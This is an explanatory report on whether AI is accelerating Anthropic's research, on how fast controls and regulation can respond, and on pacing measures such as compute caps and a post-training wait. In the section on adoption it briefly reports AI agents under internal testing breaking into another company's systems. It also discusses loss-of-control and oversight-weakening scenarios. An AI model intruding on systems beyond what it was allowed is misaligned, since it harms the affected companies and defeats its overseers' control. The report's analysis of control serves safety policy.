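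METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic adapted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

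*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) both report that other methods of calculation give different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with its unreleased models | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
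| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 matters most for the wider question. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field for a while by learning what others already know, even if the way AI research works hasn't changed. Including other companies' models reduces this effect, and the lower result suggests that the effect was substantial. The lower result may also hide a real acceleration at Anthropic, because METR had no unreleased models from the other companies to include.

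METR identified further problems with the index. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may have improved faster on these than on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later one look fast. Epoch AI filled in the gaps between releases when it studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The same caution applies to the index, since three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

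Leaving out the unreleased models would cause a different error. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, and the same rate of progress before and after it. The later unreleased models score too high to fit that pattern. Outsiders who look only at products learn of the most capable models late, and the delay can hide a change in the rate of progress.

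### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That share is of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied four-fifths of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

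Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This reasoning works for a breakthrough, which raises capability once, but less well for hiring, because a company that keeps recruiting at a faster rate can keep up a faster pace. METR had the staffing figures and may have ruled this out, but Anthropic removed the main reasons for the 80 per cent figure from the public version, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who had seen all the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

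In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic employees with access to its best unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In another study, METR (2026) found that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. In May, METR (2026) also criticised one of Anthropic's more formal surveys for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

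Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates a similar number using a different method. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats overall progress as the sum of growth in training compute and growth in software efficiency. If each supplied half of the old pace and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.

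Software improvements require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so making software progress two to three times as fast with the same experimental compute takes four to nine times the labour. The acceleration has also used up the easier ideas sooner, which further raises the labour needed. Cotra therefore estimates the present gain in labour at roughly tenfold, close to what the employees said.

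The calculation is very sensitive to its starting figure, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast, and the shares are still equal, software progress has to be 1.8 times as fast and labour a little over three times as productive. Cotra's reasoning does show that large gains for individual researchers are compatible with a much smaller gain for the company, so a twelvefold gain reported in a poll does not contradict a twofold rise in the index.

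### What Anthropic had said before

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

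In September Anthropic published the 26 per cent index and, in the document accompanying its Claude Opus 5.5 model, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Neither figure conflicts with METR's 1.9, because "1.5 or more" covers a wide range and the index measures something else. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

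The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger safeguards as its models improve, and the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has since said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

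Cotra's conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. The policy compares the present rate with the fastest earlier rate. If 2023–25 was as slow as METR suspects it may have been, a pace of 1.9 times that period's rate would fall further below 2 on the policy's comparison.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day of publication that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. An analysis that gave a separate pace for software and the growth of each input would be more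 useful than another overall figure near 2.

### The case that the feedback is still weak

Chan and colleagues, drawing on the July paper by Cunningham and colleagues, say that productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though newer systems were probably getting close. In a note for METR, two of the July paper's nine authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call its numerical estimates a loose first draft. They know least about how much a rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. They can imagine many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

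The November findings do not refute this position. METR found that training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, and Anthropic was not holding its other inputs fixed. The doubled pace could therefore come from a feedback loop that would die away if all those inputs were held fixed. But the November evidence makes it harder to dismiss the feedback as negligible, which a reader could reasonably have done in July.

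Naam's objection concerns what AI can do on real research tasks. Forecasters often measure AI ability by the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person. Figures from inside the companies show that, with a success rate of 80 per cent, AI systems could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

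Part of this gap comes from different definitions. METR times a generally skilled programmer, whereas an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmarks three to four times too high. Naam is therefore right to distrust forecasts of automated research projects that are read directly from benchmark scores.

But METR's finding is compatible with AI handling only short tasks. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and only a little by working alone. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day and checks the results may get far more done, even though no AI system there could run a project from start to finish. Naam's figures also come from OpenAI and Google, and they measure a level of ability at each company, not the pace of its research. They weaken the prediction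 that full automation is close more than they weaken the claim that assistance has already doubled one company's pace. They also strengthen METR's own worry that an index of well-specified tasks may exaggerate progress on other work.

Naam reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though how much is due to AI remains open. Rising revenue gave frontier companies more money to spend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

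Garicano and Imas's result conflicts less with METR's 80 per cent than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data, and on running AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, higher spending and AI doing the research. Separating them would require knowing how much progress an extra dollar bought when it went to agents and how much when it went to people or experiments. Until Anthropic publishes those figures, Garicano and Imas's result is a good reason to treat the 80 per cent as an upper estimate.

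METR's evidence on bottlenecks weakly favours further acceleration. METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears directly on Whitfill and Wu's problem, because if experiments had to keep growing with the largest runs, they should eventually use up the compute set aside for them. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data, and says it may have missed something important.

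### Telling a one-off speed-up from a compounding one

A graph of capability can jump once and continue at its old slope, or bend once and continue at a steeper one. Progress compounds only if the slope keeps rising. METR's headline figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it can show that the slope rose but not that it is still rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, redraws the graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

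Cotra takes seriously the possibility that better AI speeds up researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. In that case, a naive extrapolation of the November figures leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research, and the estimates of r don't settle whether it does.

More readings of the same index would help, but not quickly. dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Over six months, the index will gain about 14.5 points if that trend continues, or about 17 if the pace doubles smoothly every year. That difference of less than 3 points would be hard to notice, since unreleased models already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points from public ones of the same date. After a year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, far enough apart to notice. An index that included every frontier developer's unreleased models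 would also show whether the whole field was speeding up or one company was catching up.

The rate of progress is easier to interpret alongside a measure of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Because ideas get harder to find, a company that has doubled its pace of progress needs ever more help from AI just to maintain it. If that help keeps growing but the pace stays flat, the feedback is too weak to compound. The feedback may be strong enough if the pace rises while staff and compute grow no faster than before. Polls are too crude to measure the productivity gain, so developers would have to run trials in which some researchers work without the newest model.

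A slowdown in the supply of chips would be a stricter test. If software progress kept accelerating with a nearly constant stock of compute, that would be strong evidence for r above 1, while a slowdown in progress would support Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case. Developers could provide useful evidence without waiting for a shortage. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would allow a far better estimate of r than counting authors on published papers.

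A new model also takes time to affect research. The last three unreleased models that METR examined finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A model finished in September can have contributed little to one finished in October, so any speed-up those models produce should appear in the 2027 scores.

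## Comparing the speed of growth with the speed of control

Engineers routinely compare how fast a process grows with how fast they can correct it. In a nuclear reactor, for example, operators can control the chain reaction only because a tiny share of the neutrons arrive late.

### The reactor

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another fission. When k is exactly 1, power stays steady, but when k is 1.001, each generation of neutrons is 0.1 per cent larger than the one before.

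If each generation of neutrons in a reactor lasts 0.0001 seconds, there are 10,000 generations in a second. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, calculates that if each generation is 0.1 per cent larger than the last, power rises 22,027-fold in that second. Operators control a reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods of boron or cadmium in and out of the core, but no rod could move far enough in that time to stop the rise.

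Real reactors are slower because some neutrons are late. More than 99 per cent are "prompt" neutrons, which come out at the moment of fission. The remaining 0.65 per cent or so come from fragments of the split nucleus, which release them about 12.5 seconds later on average. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, works out the average generation time for a reactor whose prompt generations last 0.00005 seconds:

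0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

Only about one neutron in 150 is delayed, yet these few account for nearly all of the average. With k still at 1.001, BYU finds that power rises by 1.2 per cent in a second, which leaves plenty of time to move a rod. (This simple average leaves out a quick initial jump of nearly a fifth, after which power climbs by one or two per cent a second.)

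Both calculations use the same excess in each generation and differ only in generation time, by a factor of about 800. Ord's theorem shows that generation time is decisive for whether growth can reach infinity. The reactor example shows that it also matters for control, even when nobody expects infinite growth.

According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the late neutrons determine how fast the chain reaction grows only while k exceeds 1 by less than their share of all neutrons, about 0.7 per cent. Beyond that, the reaction grows on prompt neutrons alone, and the late neutrons no longer protect the reactor.

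Anyone who relies on a slow step to restrain a feedback loop should therefore check whether the loop could keep growing without it. In AI research, the slowest step appears to be training a new model, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues point out that developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though it is unclear how much they could improve it this way. If these quick improvements alone could sustain the growth, long training runs would no longer limit its pace.

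### How much faster control has to be

Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, assumes a longer prompt generation of 0.001 seconds and finds that delayed neutrons stretch the doubling time from 0.7 to 64 seconds. For comparison, he notes that the safety devices at Three Mile Island shut the reactor down within nine seconds of the event that triggered the 1979 accident. In nine seconds, a reactor that doubles every 64 seconds grows by about 10 per cent. One that doubles every 0.7 seconds grows about 8,000-fold. (The Three Mile Island accident continued after the shutdown because the fuel went on producing heat.)

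The same problem arises when balancing a stick on one hand. Most people can manage a long stick, but a very short one falls too fast for the hand to follow. In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Stein (2003) explains that the task becomes much harder with sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. From his work on an unstable research aircraft, he derives a rule of thumb that a control system should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. The nine-second shutdown roughly meets this standard, since power in Nave's example takes 92 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

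Better decisions cannot fully make up for slow ones. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that no method of balancing can keep the worst-case amplification of errors in what the person sees below

e^(pτ)

where p is the rate at which the stick falls away from upright and τ is the person's reaction delay. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is about 2.6 for a stick whose weight sits a metre above the hand, and about 6.5 for one whose weight sits a quarter of a metre above it.

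The same expression gives how much an exponential process grows during a delay of τ, so growth during the control lag is a sensible first measure of how hard control will be. It is only a rough guide for governments, because the proof covers simple systems that somebody is trying to hold steady by reacting to observations. A government can act on forecasts and rarely needs to hold a technology still.

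Control also has to be strong enough. In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Stein calculates that the final surge grew about as fast as a ten-foot broomstick falls, which is slow enough for a person to balance the stick. But the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods and switched off the automatic shutdown circuits. During the surge, the control system drove in the available rods at full speed, but they were too few and too slow to stop it. Power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein argues that the shutdown circuits would have had time to save the plant if nobody had been able to disable them.

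### The lag of institutions

For a technology that doubles at regular intervals, growth during the control lag is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Growth in a 4-month lag | Growth in a 24-month lag | Growth in a 44-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5-fold | 11-fold | 78-fold |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 64-fold | about 2,000-fold |
| 2 months | 4-fold | about 4,000-fold | about 4 million-fold |

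The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, at first doubled roughly every seven months. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold during a 24-month lag.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a correction can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

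That figure is a little unfair, because the 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers seriously addressed these models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The lag from then was 44 months, some of which was deliberately set aside for companies to prepare.

A regulator can act much faster than a parliament when a law already in force fits the problem. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made changes and restored the service in Italy about a month later. Privacy law would have been little use, however, against other problems, for example a model's ability to attack computer networks.

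An 11-fold increase may do no permanent harm, as with the early computers. What matters is the margin M, the number of times the technology can grow between the first warning sign and irreversible damage. The lag has to be shorter than

doubling time × log₂ M

If M is 100, people have about 46 months to respond when the doubling time is seven months, 27 months when it is four, and 13 months when it is two. A response that takes 24 months would be easily fast enough in the first case, barely fast enough in the second, and far too slow in the third. Nobody knows M for AI, and it probably differs greatly from one danger to another.

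The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, but in runaway growth the doubling time shrinks. In the earlier projection of a tenfold pace, software quality doubles nine times in the 17 months after full automation, a 512-fold increase. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a regulator who extrapolated from it would expect only about a 14-fold increase over the 17 months. A response that took two years would come after all nine doublings, even if it were perfectly reliable.

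Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes what such a pace might mean for decision-makers. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Speeding up technology tenfold while people stay the same is like keeping technology at its current pace and letting everyone be awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

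In an interview that Gardels describes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar comparison. Russell thinks the decisive moment comes some time before people lose control of AI, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Most people he talks to believe that moment has passed. Their belief is weak evidence that it has, since nobody has measured either duration and his contacts may not be typical. But Russell's reasoning is sound, and it means that people could already be too late while everything still appears to be working.

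Russell also says that the head of one AI company told him governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. If that is right, any estimate that assumes governments will start responding at the first warning sign is too optimistic.

### Why control gets harder as growth proceeds

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people know too little about a new technology's harms to control it early, and that by the time they understand the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He illustrated this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, with an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and advised people to prefer decisions they could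 easily reverse.

Fast growth shortens the period in which people know enough to correct a technology and can still do so without great difficulty. Suppose a technology's harms become clear when it is 100 times its original size, and it becomes too entrenched to change at 1,000 times. People have about 23 months to act if it doubles every seven months, but less than seven months if it doubles every two months.

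In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, each of which becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one kind of buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, while the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. If A happens to get more than 20 sales ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, and B never recovers.

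Changing course costs more as A's lead grows. A government could win back the next B-lover with a subsidy slightly above 0.1 when A is 21 sales ahead, but the subsidy would have to exceed 98 when A is 1,000 ahead. In the model, A may be neither the safer choice nor the more useful one in the long run.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes described how electricity supply grew in the United States, Germany and Britain. Power systems gathered equipment, engineers, investors and laws suited to the way they already worked. This "momentum", as he called it, made the systems hard to redirect, though a shock as large as a war could still change their course.

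How far this applies to AI depends on what people are trying to change. A business can often replace one company's model with another's easily, so particular products may not be locked in. Going back to working without AI is harder for a business that has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

Chan and colleagues expect oversight to weaken as people do less AI research themselves, because they will have fewer opportunities to spot problems and will lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems could check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make those checks reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

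Removing people from the research loop speeds up growth and slows control. If AI works for one week and staff then spend three weeks checking the results, a company that drops the checks cuts each round from four weeks to one. Problems also take longer to come to light because nobody is reading the results. Like delayed neutrons in a reactor, human review slows the loop only while the loop can't continue without it.

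### Harmful production that nobody directs

So far, the comparison has assumed that somebody can correct the problem once it is clear. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how that assumption might fail. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that hold back lose business, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow.

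Nobody in the story intends harm. The companies sell plentiful goods at very low prices, which makes it difficult to bring a legal case against them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human interests, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

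Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand more detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production, whoever provides it. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon hurries to rejoin them.

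If he is right, correcting one company would achieve little, because others would take over its role. A lasting correction would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them. His view also undermines the calculation of the control lag, which has no definite length if no company or government can make a lasting correction.

These are stories rather than forecasts, and the ending is their least convincing part because it requires governments to fail at every stage, even while the companies still depend on public roads, courts and electricity grids. Competition also does not always lower standards, and Critch himself cites research on industries where it improved safety. His account is more persuasive as an explanation of why a single company may not slow down even when its managers want to.

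### Reasons control may keep up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that society will have time to respond. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products. The speed of adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades too, and most slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

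On this view, the table above uses the wrong doubling time. If the use of AI in hospitals doubled every three years, it would grow by only about 60 per cent during a 24-month lag, however fast the underlying models improved. Regulators could see problems in early uses and correct them while they were still small.

The argument is strong for harms that require wide adoption, such as unsafe medical advice or mass unemployment, but weaker where one system or one user can do the damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to slow the feedback loop inside AI companies, which have adopted their own tools very quickly.

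Even very capable AI might change the physical world slowly. Chan and colleagues note that new technologies would still need experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. AI may also far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society some warning.

AI could also shorten the control lag, by speeding up safety research or helping officials analyse evidence and draft rules. The gain depends on how much of the lag consists of work that AI can do. Suppose a 24-month response includes six months of analysis and drafting, and the rest is consultation, votes and time for companies to comply. If AI did the six months' work instantly, the lag would still be 18 months. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time instead of 64-fold, which is still too much if the margin is only tenfold.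 Forethought also expects AI advisers to help significantly, but thinks the speed of human thought and institutional timetables will still limit good decisions.

The balance between attack and defence differs by field. Chan and colleagues think defenders may keep pace in cybersecurity, because AI can find and fix weaknesses at similar speeds and both tasks are largely digital. They add that slow organisational procedures could still hold defenders back. For example, a hospital might receive a fix within minutes but need weeks to approve and install it.

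Chan and colleagues are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. If infections doubled every week, they would grow about 4,000-fold during a 12-week delay in producing a vaccine, even if AI had designed it on the first day. The danger would be greater if models capable of helping an attacker arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse. Because physical defences can take years to build, they want governments to start on them now.

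## Choosing a mitigation and testing whether it stabilises

When growth is faster than control, people can slow the growth, speed up the control, or both. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two such steps. It had postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks (pretraining is the long first stage of training). It would also wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using that model to improve later ones.

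The postponement probably slows AI less than the 14-day wait, though it sounds like the bigger sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model, while research continues during a single postponement. The postponement still had some value for control. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

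Five tests help to show whether a measure would stabilise a runaway process:

- **Feedback:** does it weaken or slow the loop for as long as it lasts, or only postpone the same growth?
- **Overhang:** how much unused capacity builds up, ready for a sudden jump when the restriction ends?
- **Breakout:** how long would a party that leaves need to reach the forbidden capability? The others need at least that long to notice and respond.
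- **Partial adoption:** if some capable parties stay out, do they gain on those who join?
- **Reversal:** if the measure turns out to be a mistake, can people undo it?

### How large a jump a restriction stores up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions under which restricting compute would lead to rapid progress later. The restriction must end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and developers must be able to catch up to where they would otherwise have been.

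Suppose, with invented but not outlandish rates, that an agreement stops all frontier training for two years. Meanwhile software efficiency triples every year and the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5-fold every year. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* measures a model's capability by its effective training compute, which grows with the hardware's performance multiplied by the software's efficiency. On that measure, the first model trained after the agreement could exceed the last one before it by a factor of

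3² × 2.5² = 9 × 6.25 ≈ 56

An agreement that froze only the size of training runs would lead to a much smaller jump when it ended. Developers could keep training new models with better software, so the ninefold gain from software would arrive gradually over the two years, and only the 6.25-fold gain from extra chips would remain for the end.

Without any agreement, effective compute would also have risen 56-fold over the two years, doubling about every four months. The halt therefore doesn't produce more capable AI in the end, but it packs two years of growth into a single training run. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. A vaccine factory or a trained inspectorate set up during the halt will still be there when growth resumes, but safety research that depends on studying each new model will have had none to study.

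Lifting the limits gradually makes the growth less abrupt, but the potential for growth that accumulated under them takes a long time to use up, because software and chips keep improving in the meantime.

| How the parties lift the halt | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Jump still in store two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 56-fold in one training run | About 2 weeks | None |
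| Catching up over two years | 56-fold a year | 2.1 months | None |
| Catching up over four years | 21-fold a year | 2.8 months | 7.5-fold |
| At the old pace | 7.5-fold a year | 4.1 months | 56-fold |
| More slowly than the old pace | 3-fold a year | 7.6 months | About 350-fold |

The last column also gives the jump a party could make by breaking the agreement at that point. A slow release is safer if everyone keeps to it, but more dangerous if they don't. Even on the four-year schedule, growth is much faster than it was before the halt.

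It would be better to store up less during the freeze. If chip production stopped too, the jump would fall from 56-fold to 9-fold. Software might also improve more slowly when developers have less compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of task AI can complete. If the freeze cut software's yearly gain from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold while chip production continued, the jump would fall from 56-fold to about 19-fold. But the model assumes that software alone can't cause runaway growth, so it isn't evidence that a cap would prevent such growth.

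A developer might not use all of the stored capacity at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, and that larger projects take longer to prepare. This is somewhat reassuring about future purchases, but less so when the chips are already installed and a rival may be about to use its own.

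### Caps on compute

A cap can limit the size of a training run or the share of a company's chips that it uses for research. Compute is attractive to limit because frontier AI needs a lot of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring American developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from other research, so it would require companies to publish nearly everything they do with the 25 per cent. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all the work but share the results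 with its competitors.

In the standard growth model, if λ is 0.6, a tenfold cut in research compute reduces the growth rate to a quarter. The tenfold speed-up in progress that took 4.1 years in the earlier example would then take about 16. That is a long delay, but growth would still accelerate, because a cap on compute leaves r unchanged.

AI Futures Project itself objects that a fixed share gains most of its extra time early, while the systems are still fairly weak, and less later, when they are more dangerous and could help more with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate. It also proposes a tax, rising with the amount used, on research compute below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop against evasion.

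A developer could evade the cap by having a "customer" use the 70 per cent to generate training data and sell it back, so AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' use of the models. Breakout is also quick under such a cap, because a company that leaves can move its chips back to research at once.

A country's laws can bind every developer in it, which matters because a company that holds back voluntarily loses customers, investors and staff. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements.

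If American developers slowed down, foreign developers would gain on them, though perhaps by less than one would expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind, and 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy American outputs and use proven methods. A slowdown would leave them less to copy. Each step in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up a large part of its compute falls back less than one might think. At the rates in the overhang example, losing half of it sets a developer back about four months. AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Both estimates depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is hard to observe, but they suggest that the United States could restrain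 itself for some months without losing the lead.

### Speed limits and checkpoints

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress but not a halt. He thought that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit reports that he favoured checkpoints. When a model reached a defined capability, its developer would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before going further or releasing it.

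Amodei (2026) proposed the universal wait in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rather than in the essay. He suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend substantially. During that time nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod".

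Delayed neutrons would be a closer comparison than a control rod. A control rod reduces how much each generation adds, but the wait makes each round longer without changing its gain. If a round takes three months and everything stops for another three, progress runs at half speed. If AI later cuts the round to one month, the same wait reduces progress to a quarter of its unrestrained speed. The wait therefore slows progress by a larger factor as the rounds get shorter. It also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out growth to infinity in a finite time.

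People and older models would keep working during the wait. Lifland calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they come from an organisation that wants a much longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, the initial wait would provide only a fraction of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

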